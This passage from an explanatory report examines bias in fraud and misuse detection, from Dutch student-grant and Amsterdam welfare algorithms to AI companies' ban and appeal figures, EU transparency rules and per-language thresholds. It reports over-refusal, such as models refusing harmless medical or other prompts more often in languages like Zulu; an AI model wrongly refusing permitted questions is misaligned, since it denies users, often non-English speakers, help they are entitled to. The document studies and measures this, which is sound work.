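The staff's choices created a further gap. Among students with a high-risk score in 2014, staff chose about 12% of those with a non-European background and about 2% of those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that their instructions could explain the gap. The instructions excluded student housing from home visits and told staff to check whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people shared the home. A student renting a room from her aunt near her parents would look suspicious on several counts,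 while a student in a university residence would not be visited.

Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. These rates are calculated over all students in each group, because nobody knows how many of the unvisited students were honest. If nearly all students in both groups were honest, the ratio of false-positive rates would also be about three to one.

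Staff chose these students 6.2 times as often, but unfounded visits were only three times as common. If nearly everyone chosen was visited, a larger share of these students' visits must have ended in a finding of misuse. Their flags were therefore apparently correct more often, even though innocent students in the group were more likely to be visited. Chouldechova's equation can produce this combination when misuse is more common in one group, but the combination doesn't establish that misuse was more common among these students. Staff may have had stronger grounds for suspicion in their cases, or the visits may have been biased. DUO also checked some students at random, but too few for Algorithm Audit to compare the groups' true rates of misuse.

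#### How the courts and the government responded

The education minister stopped the risk-based checks in June 2023, after journalists reported on them. In March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The ministry stressed that this did not imply deliberate selection by DUO or its staff, according to a reply in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette.

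The justification failed partly because the criteria were poor predictors. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from November 2024, says random checks in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education had too little predictive value. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the data protection authority also found DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

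On October 29, 2024, a court in Overijssel threw out the evidence from a check on one student because the selection had been discriminatory. The minister expected other courts to do the same, so he decided to cancel all fines and repayments from 2012 to June 2023, for about 10,000 students. In 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled against an earlier Dutch system, SyRI, for a different reason. It found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

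In April 2026, the government accepted that it was liable for damages. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026), it will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were penalised. The scheme will cost an estimated €80 million, half of it for administration. The ministry accepts that some of the money will go to students who did cheat.

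By those numbers, about 55% of home visits led to no penalty. That percentage is a share of flagged cases, and it's only a rough measure of error, because a visit could miss real misuse and the evidence behind the other 45% is no longer legally usable.

DUO has checked students at random since June 2023. The Dutch Ministry of Education is working on a new risk model but, according to its *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), doesn't have enough clean, reliable data on past checks to validate one. This is the selective labels problem from the previous section, since most of the old records describe students selected through a discriminatory process.

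#### Looking for bias without data on nationality

DUO's problem went unnoticed for over a decade. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor could have found it without knowing anyone's background. Its program sorted about 215,000 students into clusters with similar education, age and distance, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which high-risk scores varied most.

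The analysis grouped students into three clusters. In the most heavily flagged cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk score, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The researchers used the statistics office's data to estimate that 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

An AI company without nationality data could run a similar search. But the program sorted students by the same three facts that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find a cluster with high scores. The researchers learned only from the outside data that this cluster contained many students with a migration background. They had to compare rates of high-risk scores instead of error rates, because they had true outcomes for only 3,179 students.

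### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Outsiders know much less about the system Sweden's social insurance agency uses to look for benefit fraud. Nolan told Computer Weekly that there was enough evidence of a violation of the right to equality to stop the system immediately, and warned of a scandal like the Dutch one. He also said the authorities' "opaque response" made it impossible to understand how the system worked. His warning may be right, but nobody outside the agency can calculate how often the system flags innocent people of foreign origin without the agency's data.

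The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran its own fairness analyses, which found disparities by age and nationality, among other characteristics. One of its models scores almost a million requests a year for advances, which are early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that it says show "consistent, statistically significant bias", according to Computer Weekly.

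With so many requests, even a very small disparity can be statistically significant. Suppose the model refers 5% of 800,000 requests from British citizens and 5.2% of 200,000 requests from foreigners. That gap would almost never arise by chance, but it amounts to only one extra referral for every 500 requests from foreigners. A referral rate of 15% for foreigners would also be statistically significant, and far more serious. To judge the DWP's model, we would need to know how large the gap was and whether it was measured among all applicants or only honest ones.

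### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam was far more open, and complied immediately when Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023. This let Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw study the city's model, Smart Check, from its first version to its failure.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay money she urgently needs. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, and the city wanted to reduce that share.

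Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It chose a model type that shows how much each input adds to the score, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

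The training data had two weaknesses. Labelling an application as worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices. Also, over half of the applications in the data had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

#### Four ways to measure the first version's errors

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

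| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate (flagged ÷ all applicants) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags per applicant (wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ those who needed no investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch applicants. But its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, so precision alone would suggest a bias against Dutch applicants.

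The rates are far higher than ordinary applicants would face. They imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating, and a model flags more people when so many cases look suspicious.

Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags per applicant because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of unnecessary investigations. This is easy to explain to the public but doesn't treat innocent people equally. If the city had cut wrong flags to 13.7% of non-Dutch applicants, it would still have flagged about 34% of the innocent people in that group, compared with 26% of innocent Dutch applicants. This is because the same number of wrong flags per applicant would have fallen on fewer innocent people.

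The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model produced 30% more wrong flags per applicant among people without Dutch citizenship than among people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The nationality gap appeared even though the model was not given nationality, just as a gap appeared in Adobe's fraud model even though it was not given the country.

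Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before replacing people with a model. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

#### The correction and the objections to it

The city then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants who needed investigation and more weight to those who did not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

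Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had widened. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city later told the journalists that its own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the average for migrants could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such gaps would be hard to find. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates wanted the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

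#### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in mid-2023. Flags could now lead to investigations, although the model didn't decide anyone's benefit. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the score too much.

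The bias, again measured as wrong flags per applicant, now ran in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was also supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing applications that needed one.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations came from a threshold that was too low. That would be unsurprising, since half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

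Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear in about one pilot in six. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the training data, and a correction made for the earlier group may have overshot as a result. In either case, the equal rates in the tests poorly predicted the pilot's results.

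#### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

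The city sent applications back to its caseworkers, whose errors it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but repeatedly postponed it. City officials replied to the story that Amsterdam had long tried to trust applicants and avoid punishing mistakes, but that national law creates distrust and obliges cities to punish.

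The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". That was true in the tests before the pilot, but the entry omits what happened after them.

### What carries over to AI services

Proxies can cause bias whoever runs the system. DUO's three criteria disadvantaged students with a migration background although none of them mentioned it, and an AI service's checks on shared addresses, foreign cards and VPNs could do the same to Asha. The DUO case also suggests that a company should examine its written instructions to reviewers. If an AI provider told reviewers to prioritize accounts with a prepaid card and a VPN, it could flag more innocent people in some countries even if its automated score were fair.

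A human reviewer is therefore not always a safeguard. Amsterdam worried that staff would trust the score too much and leave its errors in place. At DUO, reviewers departed from the score and widened the gap. To find out which happens in its own reviews, an AI company would have to compare how often reviewers confirm flags with the same score from different regions, then check which decisions were right.

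The feedback loops described in the previous section are a risk in both settings. Algorithm Audit describes a magnifying-glass effect at DUO, where checking one group more closely uncovered more misuse in that group. The damage can last for years. Three years after the old checks ended, the ministry still didn't have enough reliable data to validate DUO's successor model.

However, even if an AI company knew every user's nationality, it would find it harder than DUO to establish which of its flags were wrong. A student may be able to prove with a rental contract that she lives at her registered address, but when Asha asks about a toxin, no document can prove what she intends to do with the answer.

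Base rates of misuse probably differ too. Suppose a detector catches 80% of misuse and flags 2% of innocent people. If 3% of applicants commit fraud, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients estimated, about 55% of its flags will be correct. If one AI user in 1,000 is trying to do serious harm, about 4% of its flags will be correct. So the share of wrong flags in a welfare system can't be used to estimate the share in an AI service.

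Finally, a wrong flag usually harms a welfare applicant more than it harms Asha. An investigation can delay the applicant's rent money, while a biology flag may only send a question to a weaker model, although a ban could do a student or programmer much more harm. A missed case can also be much worse for an AI provider than for a city, because a city can try to reclaim a wrongly paid benefit but nobody can reverse a biological attack. An AI company could therefore defend a higher false-positive rate than Amsterdam was willing to accept. That argument supports a lower threshold for flagging dangerous requests in every language, but it doesn't justify flagging innocent users in Delhi more often than those in Toronto.

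## Bans, appeals and what companies publish

If an AI service bans Asha, she can appeal. A company that overturns a ban has usually concluded that it flagged the user wrongly. Of the data AI companies publish, appeal counts are therefore the closest to the investigation records that auditors used to study DUO, but they are much easier to misread.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026).

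| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals ÷ bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans ÷ appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans ÷ all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but overturned bans grew 25-fold. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals, a success rate of 2.9%, so the rate was fairly steady for a year before it tripled.

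Anthropic's page doesn't explain the jump. New checks may have been less accurate, or one faulty rule may have banned thousands of innocent people whom the company later reinstated. Reviewers may also have become more lenient. Some appeals in each period probably concern bans from the period before, so the shares are less exact when bans are rising this fast.

The totals also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported region, which reviewers should uphold under Anthropic's rules.

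### What overturned bans can show

Anthropic's page doesn't show how many innocent users the company has or how many of them it banned, so neither 0.37% nor 10.6% is a false-positive rate.

The two percentages can be used to estimate the share of bans that were wrong, if reviewers always decide correctly and innocent people are at least as likely to appeal as guilty ones. At least 0.37% of bans would be wrong, because that many were overturned. At most 10.6% would be wrong, because that share of appeals succeeded and innocent people would make up at least as large a share of appeals as of bans. The number of wrongly banned accounts would then be between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

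Even this wide range depends on doubtful assumptions. An innocent student may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, while a reseller whose income depends on Claude may appeal every ban. Some people also appeal without good grounds. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025.

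A company's own review doesn't settle who was innocent, because reviewers make mistakes too. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, lets users take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes with very large platforms in the same half-year, and 85.5% went against the platform. People probably pursued the strongest cases, so this isn't a typical error rate.

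Many bans may also fall on accounts that a program created in bulk, whose owners rarely appeal. If 10 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were of such accounts, the 42,000 overturned bans would be 3% of the rest. A company could lower its share of overturned bans by catching more bots, without treating any human user better.

Reversal rates are also hard to compare between companies. Very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome, but the share was 93.5% at the fashion retailer Shein, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. A seller disputing the removal of a dress has a very different case from someone disputing the removal of a violent video, so Anthropic's rate of 10.6% doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok.

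A sudden change within one company can still be informative. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta was wrongly blocking at least somewhat more content, but doesn't estimate how much, because some people and groups are more willing to appeal than others. Anthropic's jump also suggests that it banned more innocent people than before, but doesn't show how many.

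### How language and region could affect an appeal

Differences in who appeals can hide a regional gap or make it appear reversed. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two regions. Region A has a million innocent users and region B has 200,000, so an innocent user in B is five times as likely to be banned. In A, 40% of the wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers reinstate 80% of them, or 320 people. In B, only 10% appeal and reviewers reinstate half of them, or 50 people. Anyone who judged by overturned bans would think the company made most of its mistakes in region A.

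The best-documented barrier is a shortage of reviewers who know the language, though the evidence comes from social networks. Research reported by The Media Leader, based on transparency reports from 2023 and 2024, found that X had no moderators for the national languages of 16 million, or 14%, of its EU users. The same was true of 16% of LinkedIn's EU users and 7% of Snapchat's. Under the DSA (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), these staff counts include people who handle complaints, so the shortage probably affects appeals too.

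Under the EU's reporting rules, moderators need only level B2, or upper intermediate, to count as knowing a language, and that may not be enough to recognise slang or sarcasm. A moderator who speaks three languages also counts once for each, although she can review only one post at a time.

Reviewers sometimes judge content they can't understand. In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) describes how Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated TikTok videos from across Africa. When he couldn't understand a video, he usually left it up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it. If many people had reported it, he took it down. So an organised group could have had a harmless video removed by reporting it often enough.

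TikTok told the Christian Science Monitor that it moderates in many languages and is expanding its coverage, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover. A Hausa speaker therefore can't tell whether the tools that checked her video cover Hausa. Chamisa founded a company that builds moderation tools for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He also describes a Kenyan who posted in Swahili, lost his TikTok account and got it back on appeal without ever learning why, so language may have had nothing to do with it.

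Other barriers are plausible, but there is little evidence of how much they matter at AI companies. If Asha received a ban notice in English, she might misunderstand the accusation and answer the wrong point. If the appeal form accepted only English, she might give up, or use a translator that blurred the difference between studying a toxin and making one. OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that a human reviews appeals against account terminations, but it did not say which languages those reviewers read.

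Identity documents could be another obstacle. OpenAI's identity check doesn't accept documents from unsupported countries, though that doesn't mean a banned user needs a document to appeal. Having one doesn't guarantee success either. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, sent Meta her identity documents after hackers seized her accounts and Meta deleted them. She made no progress until the New York Times intervened, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

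### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

The best-known assessment of moderation errors in two languages also concerns Meta, which commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine how it had moderated posts during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021. BSR's report, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had also failed to remove content that broke its rules more often in Hebrew than in Arabic.

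BSR found no intentional bias but identified several causes of the gap. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect. A wrongly removed post could count against its author's account, much as false content flags could count against Asha's. BSR's public report didn't give error rates, so readers couldn't tell how large the gap was.

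Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it built a Hebrew classifier. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wasn't using that classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta's system normally required 80% certainty that a comment was hostile before hiding it, but Meta had also temporarily lowered that threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

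If the scores were well calibrated, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25% were harmless. BSR's findings about Palestinian Arabic are a reason to doubt the calibration. This is a documented case of a large company deliberately setting a stricter threshold for one region, though the company used it to hide comments on a social network, not to ban users of an AI service.

In March 2026, Meta said it would let AI decide more bans and appeals. It says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A lower overall error rate could hide a worse result for one language. Suppose 5% of decisions concern Arabic, and staff get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. If AI cut the error rate to 8.2% elsewhere but raised it to 18% in Arabic, Meta would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Arabic speakers could also have trouble on appeal if a system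 with the same weakness reviewed their cases.

### What AI companies publish

OpenAI publishes less about its bans worldwide than Anthropic does. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gave counts of government requests and child-safety reports and linked to the company's EU reports, but had no worldwide count of bans or appeals.

OpenAI's EU report for 2024 comes closest to addressing language. OpenAI says that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, and that the improvement was consistent across 98% of the languages tested. These figures compare the new model with the old one and don't show whether it works equally well in every language. For example, if English had risen from 60 to 85 points and Hindi from 40 to 57, both would have improved by about 42%, but the gap between them would have grown from 20 points to 28. OpenAI also names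 nine languages besides English in which the new model beat the old model's English performance, but the list doesn't include Hindi or Arabic.

The number of suspensions OpenAI reports can be much higher than the number of people who lost access. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings as suspensions of service and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several.

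Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and Anthropic says the EU's template doesn't always suit the service. Google's EU reports cover the services that the European Commission has designated as very large. In the first half of 2025, Google listed these as Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini app.

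As of late 2026, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main transparency page breaks down flags, bans or errors by country or language. Both companies also publish data for 2025 in the EU's standard format, but the rules required only very large services to report accuracy by language, and neither company had a service in that category that year.

Social networks show that companies can break down enforcement figures by country. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and banned over 43,000 accounts there, according to figures Chamisa cites. But these totals don't show how many of the banned users had broken the rules.

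### Accuracy by language under EU law

The DSA goes further than voluntary reports by requiring some companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The requirement applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format for companies' reports. Companies must give accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision, and recall (the share of violations caught). If only the images in a post break the rules, the post doesn't count towards any language. The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025.

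*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight social networks. The table shows each company's overall figures and how it broke them down.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
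| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

Only four of the eight gave figures by language. The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere lists as reporting by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used country as a proxy. That would count a Russian speaker in Latvia under Latvian, though the breakdown is meant to find errors that depend on language.

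A system can also be highly accurate and still miss most violations. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, a system that never flags anything is 99% accurate. YouTube's figures are close to this example, with 98.9% accuracy for a system that caught about one violation in 700.

The rules don't require a false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from the three measures if they all describe the same set of posts. X's precision and recall imply that for every 1,000 violations it caught, it wrongly flagged about 2 harmless posts and missed about 14 violations. These errors make up 1.2% of the posts, so there were about 1,350 posts for every 1,000 violations caught. About 75% of the posts were therefore violations, and X flagged about 0.6% of the harmless ones.

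The same calculation shows that the platforms' figures have little in common. At YouTube, about 1% of the posts broke the rules, and the system flagged only a few harmless posts in a million. At TikTok, about 96% broke the rules, and the system flagged roughly 60% of the few harmless ones. TikTok probably measured its system mainly on videos that already looked suspicious, since it almost certainly doesn't flag 60% of all harmless videos. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 89%.

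Differences like these could also arise between languages on a single platform. If a company tested accuracy on random posts in French but only on reported posts in Bulgarian, the gap in accuracy would partly reflect how it chose the posts. Davy calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". That seems too harsh for figures from a company that tests every language the same way, but the format doesn't require this.

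Other figures in the reports are unreliable too. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database had only 150,000. X reported nearly 21 million, but the database had none.

### Which AI services the EU rules cover

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. European Commission (2026), a list updated on November 6, gives it 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search, Bing and X are also on the list, but Claude and the Gemini app are not. Anthropic says its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold for designation in the six months to October 2025.

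OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties, according to PPC Land (2026). Its first report under them is due by the end of February 2027, six months after designation. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists other companies' reports up to August 2026 but none yet for ChatGPT.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the report will cover. The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the status of the chat function remains open. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of chat as a related system, but that wouldn't necessarily produce error rates for chat.

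Even a complete report could leave out Asha's language, Hindi. OpenAI wouldn't have to report accuracy in Hindi, Arabic, Mandarin or Yoruba, even for users in Berlin, because none of them is an official EU language. The duty also concerns content moderation. If a service banned Asha because strangers had misused her shared IP address, the mistake wouldn't be tied to any language and might not appear in the accuracy figures.

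## Ways to narrow the gap and what they cost

A service that doesn't record nationality can't calculate how often it flags innocent people of each nationality. It can still measure gaps between languages or countries of residence. It needs those figures before it changes anything, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

### Four ways to measure the gap

The easiest way to test a content check is to send it the same harmless questions in several languages and count the refusals or flags. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu, about eight out of 400. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages.

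Matched prompts pose almost no privacy risk because they involve no real users, but they are hard to write well. *How I Aligned Your Model* removed the dangerous words from harmful prompts, translated what was left and filled the gaps with harmless words. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the test probably overstates false refusals. Even a good translation can change a question. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts that had given Zhang and colleagues unusual results, and found cultural or conceptual gaps in 12 of them. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check the test cases, because a translated prompt mainly tests how a system handles translations.

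Counting only refusals can also miss part of the problem. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, possibly because they reacted to dangerous-sounding words. Languages differed more clearly in how often models gave irrelevant or incoherent answers, which happened more with prompts in African languages than with prompts in English.

Matched prompts can't test account checks, but an auditor can test them by opening pairs of accounts that differ in one signal. For example, the auditor could open two accounts in Delhi, ask the same questions at the same pace and pay with similar cards, but connect to one through a household IP address and to the other through one shared by hundreds of people. If the service bans more of the accounts on shared addresses, the address is probably the reason.

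It's difficult for an audit of misuse detection to change only a user's language or only their location. The election audit in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) matched both the location and the browser language of its automated visitors to the country it was studying. This made the visitors realistic, but if an audit of misuse detection changed both together, its results wouldn't show which one had caused a flag.

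Test accounts are also fake, so a flag on one may be correct. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports bans and failed IP checks early on. With its final settings, the study lost only one account, whose rented American IP address appeared to be outside the United States. An auditor who didn't notice the address might have blamed the invented user's profile for the loss.

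Detecting a rise in the ban rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 accounts in each group. AI agents could make it practical to run that many. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that each run an account as a persona with a set age, race, education, home city and political outlook. This method exposes little personal data, but a test that looks abusive could damage the reputation of an IP address that real people share.

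The company can measure errors among its real users by reviewing a random sample of those it has flagged. Suppose it has flagged 20,000 of its million users in a region. Staff review 500 of the flagged users and find that 480 did nothing wrong, which implies about 19,200 wrong flags. Because misuse is rare, nearly all of the million users are innocent, so the false-positive rate is about 1.9%. The company can calculate this without reading unflagged users' conversations.

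The miss rate is much harder to measure. If 200 of the 980,000 unflagged users were misusing the service, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about one of them. Reviewers may also be biased against anyone they know the system has flagged. Adding unflagged users to the review would hide who was flagged, but staff would then read more innocent people's conversations.

Once a company has reviewed enough cases, it can search for badly treated groups with a method from *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023). Cherian and Candès tested the method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They searched 58 groups, defined by combinations of race, gender and age, for false-positive rates at least five percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of mistaken findings to 10%. The method needs only the system's decisions, the true outcomes and the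 group labels, so an outside auditor could use it without learning how the detector works.

If the group of interest is a nationality, the company needs to know which users belong to it. It could ask users, but those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and people it has already banned may never see the question. It could also guess users' nationalities. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) used a small language model to identify users' countries from their profiles. The model's precision was 83.5% on a sample of 200, as judged by a stronger model.

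Wrong guesses about people's nationality tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the actual false-positive rates are 2% for one nationality and 6% for another, and 16.5% of the people assigned to each nationality belong to the other. The measured rates would be 2.7% and 5.3%, so a threefold gap would look twofold.

Asking users their nationality and guessing it both create a record that the company could later leak or misuse. For the DUO audit, the Dutch statistics office avoided this by keeping the personal data and releasing only group figures. M Y and colleagues point out that their method of setting thresholds by country also needs only group figures, to which a company could add random noise to protect individuals.

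### Separate thresholds for each language

If harmless Hindi questions are flagged too often, the quickest remedy is a higher threshold for Hindi. The invented classifier from the discussion of Fable 5's safety margin gave harmless questions an average score of 10 in English and 20 in Hindi. Suppose harmful questions average 50 in both languages, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

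| Language and threshold | Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| English, 30 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Hindi, 30 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Hindi, 35 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Hindi, 40 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Raising the Hindi threshold from 30 to 40 gives Asha the same false-positive rate as her English-speaking classmate, but the service misses seven times as many harmful Hindi questions. With 100,000 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones, the change would prevent about 13,600 false flags and let through about 14 more harmful questions. The change is worth making only if a missed harmful question does less damage than about 1,000 false flags. That could be true if the missed questions involve insults, but hardly if they ask for help with a biological weapon.

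The tradeoff is much better if the classifier scores everything in Hindi 10 points too high, so that harmful questions average 60. A threshold of 40 would then give Hindi the same error rates as English.

A company can compare the AUC in each language to find out which situation it is in. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programs that detect hidden statistical marks in AI-written text. With one threshold for eleven languages, one detector caught none of the marked text, although its average AUC was 0.986. With a threshold for each language, it caught 80%. The detector could distinguish marked from unmarked text, but the shared threshold was too high. Another detector, with an average AUC of 0.953, improved only from 62.6% to 63.2%, so separate thresholds don't always help much even when the AUC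 is high.

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a separate threshold for each language in a system that labels easy cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a person. The system sorted news articles in 16 African languages by topic, and the target was to mislabel no more than 10% of all articles. A shared threshold met this target on average, but only 79.5% of the labels the system gave Somali articles were right. With a separate threshold for Somali, 94.4% were right, but the system sent 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%.

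Setting the thresholds took only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. Developers of a misuse detector would probably have to choose the examples more deliberately, because 200 random chatbot prompts might not include any harmful ones. The examples must also resemble what the service receives. In a second test, which classified the mood of tweets, the researchers set thresholds on one published part of the data and applied them to another, and the guarantee failed for Moroccan Arabic, Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin.

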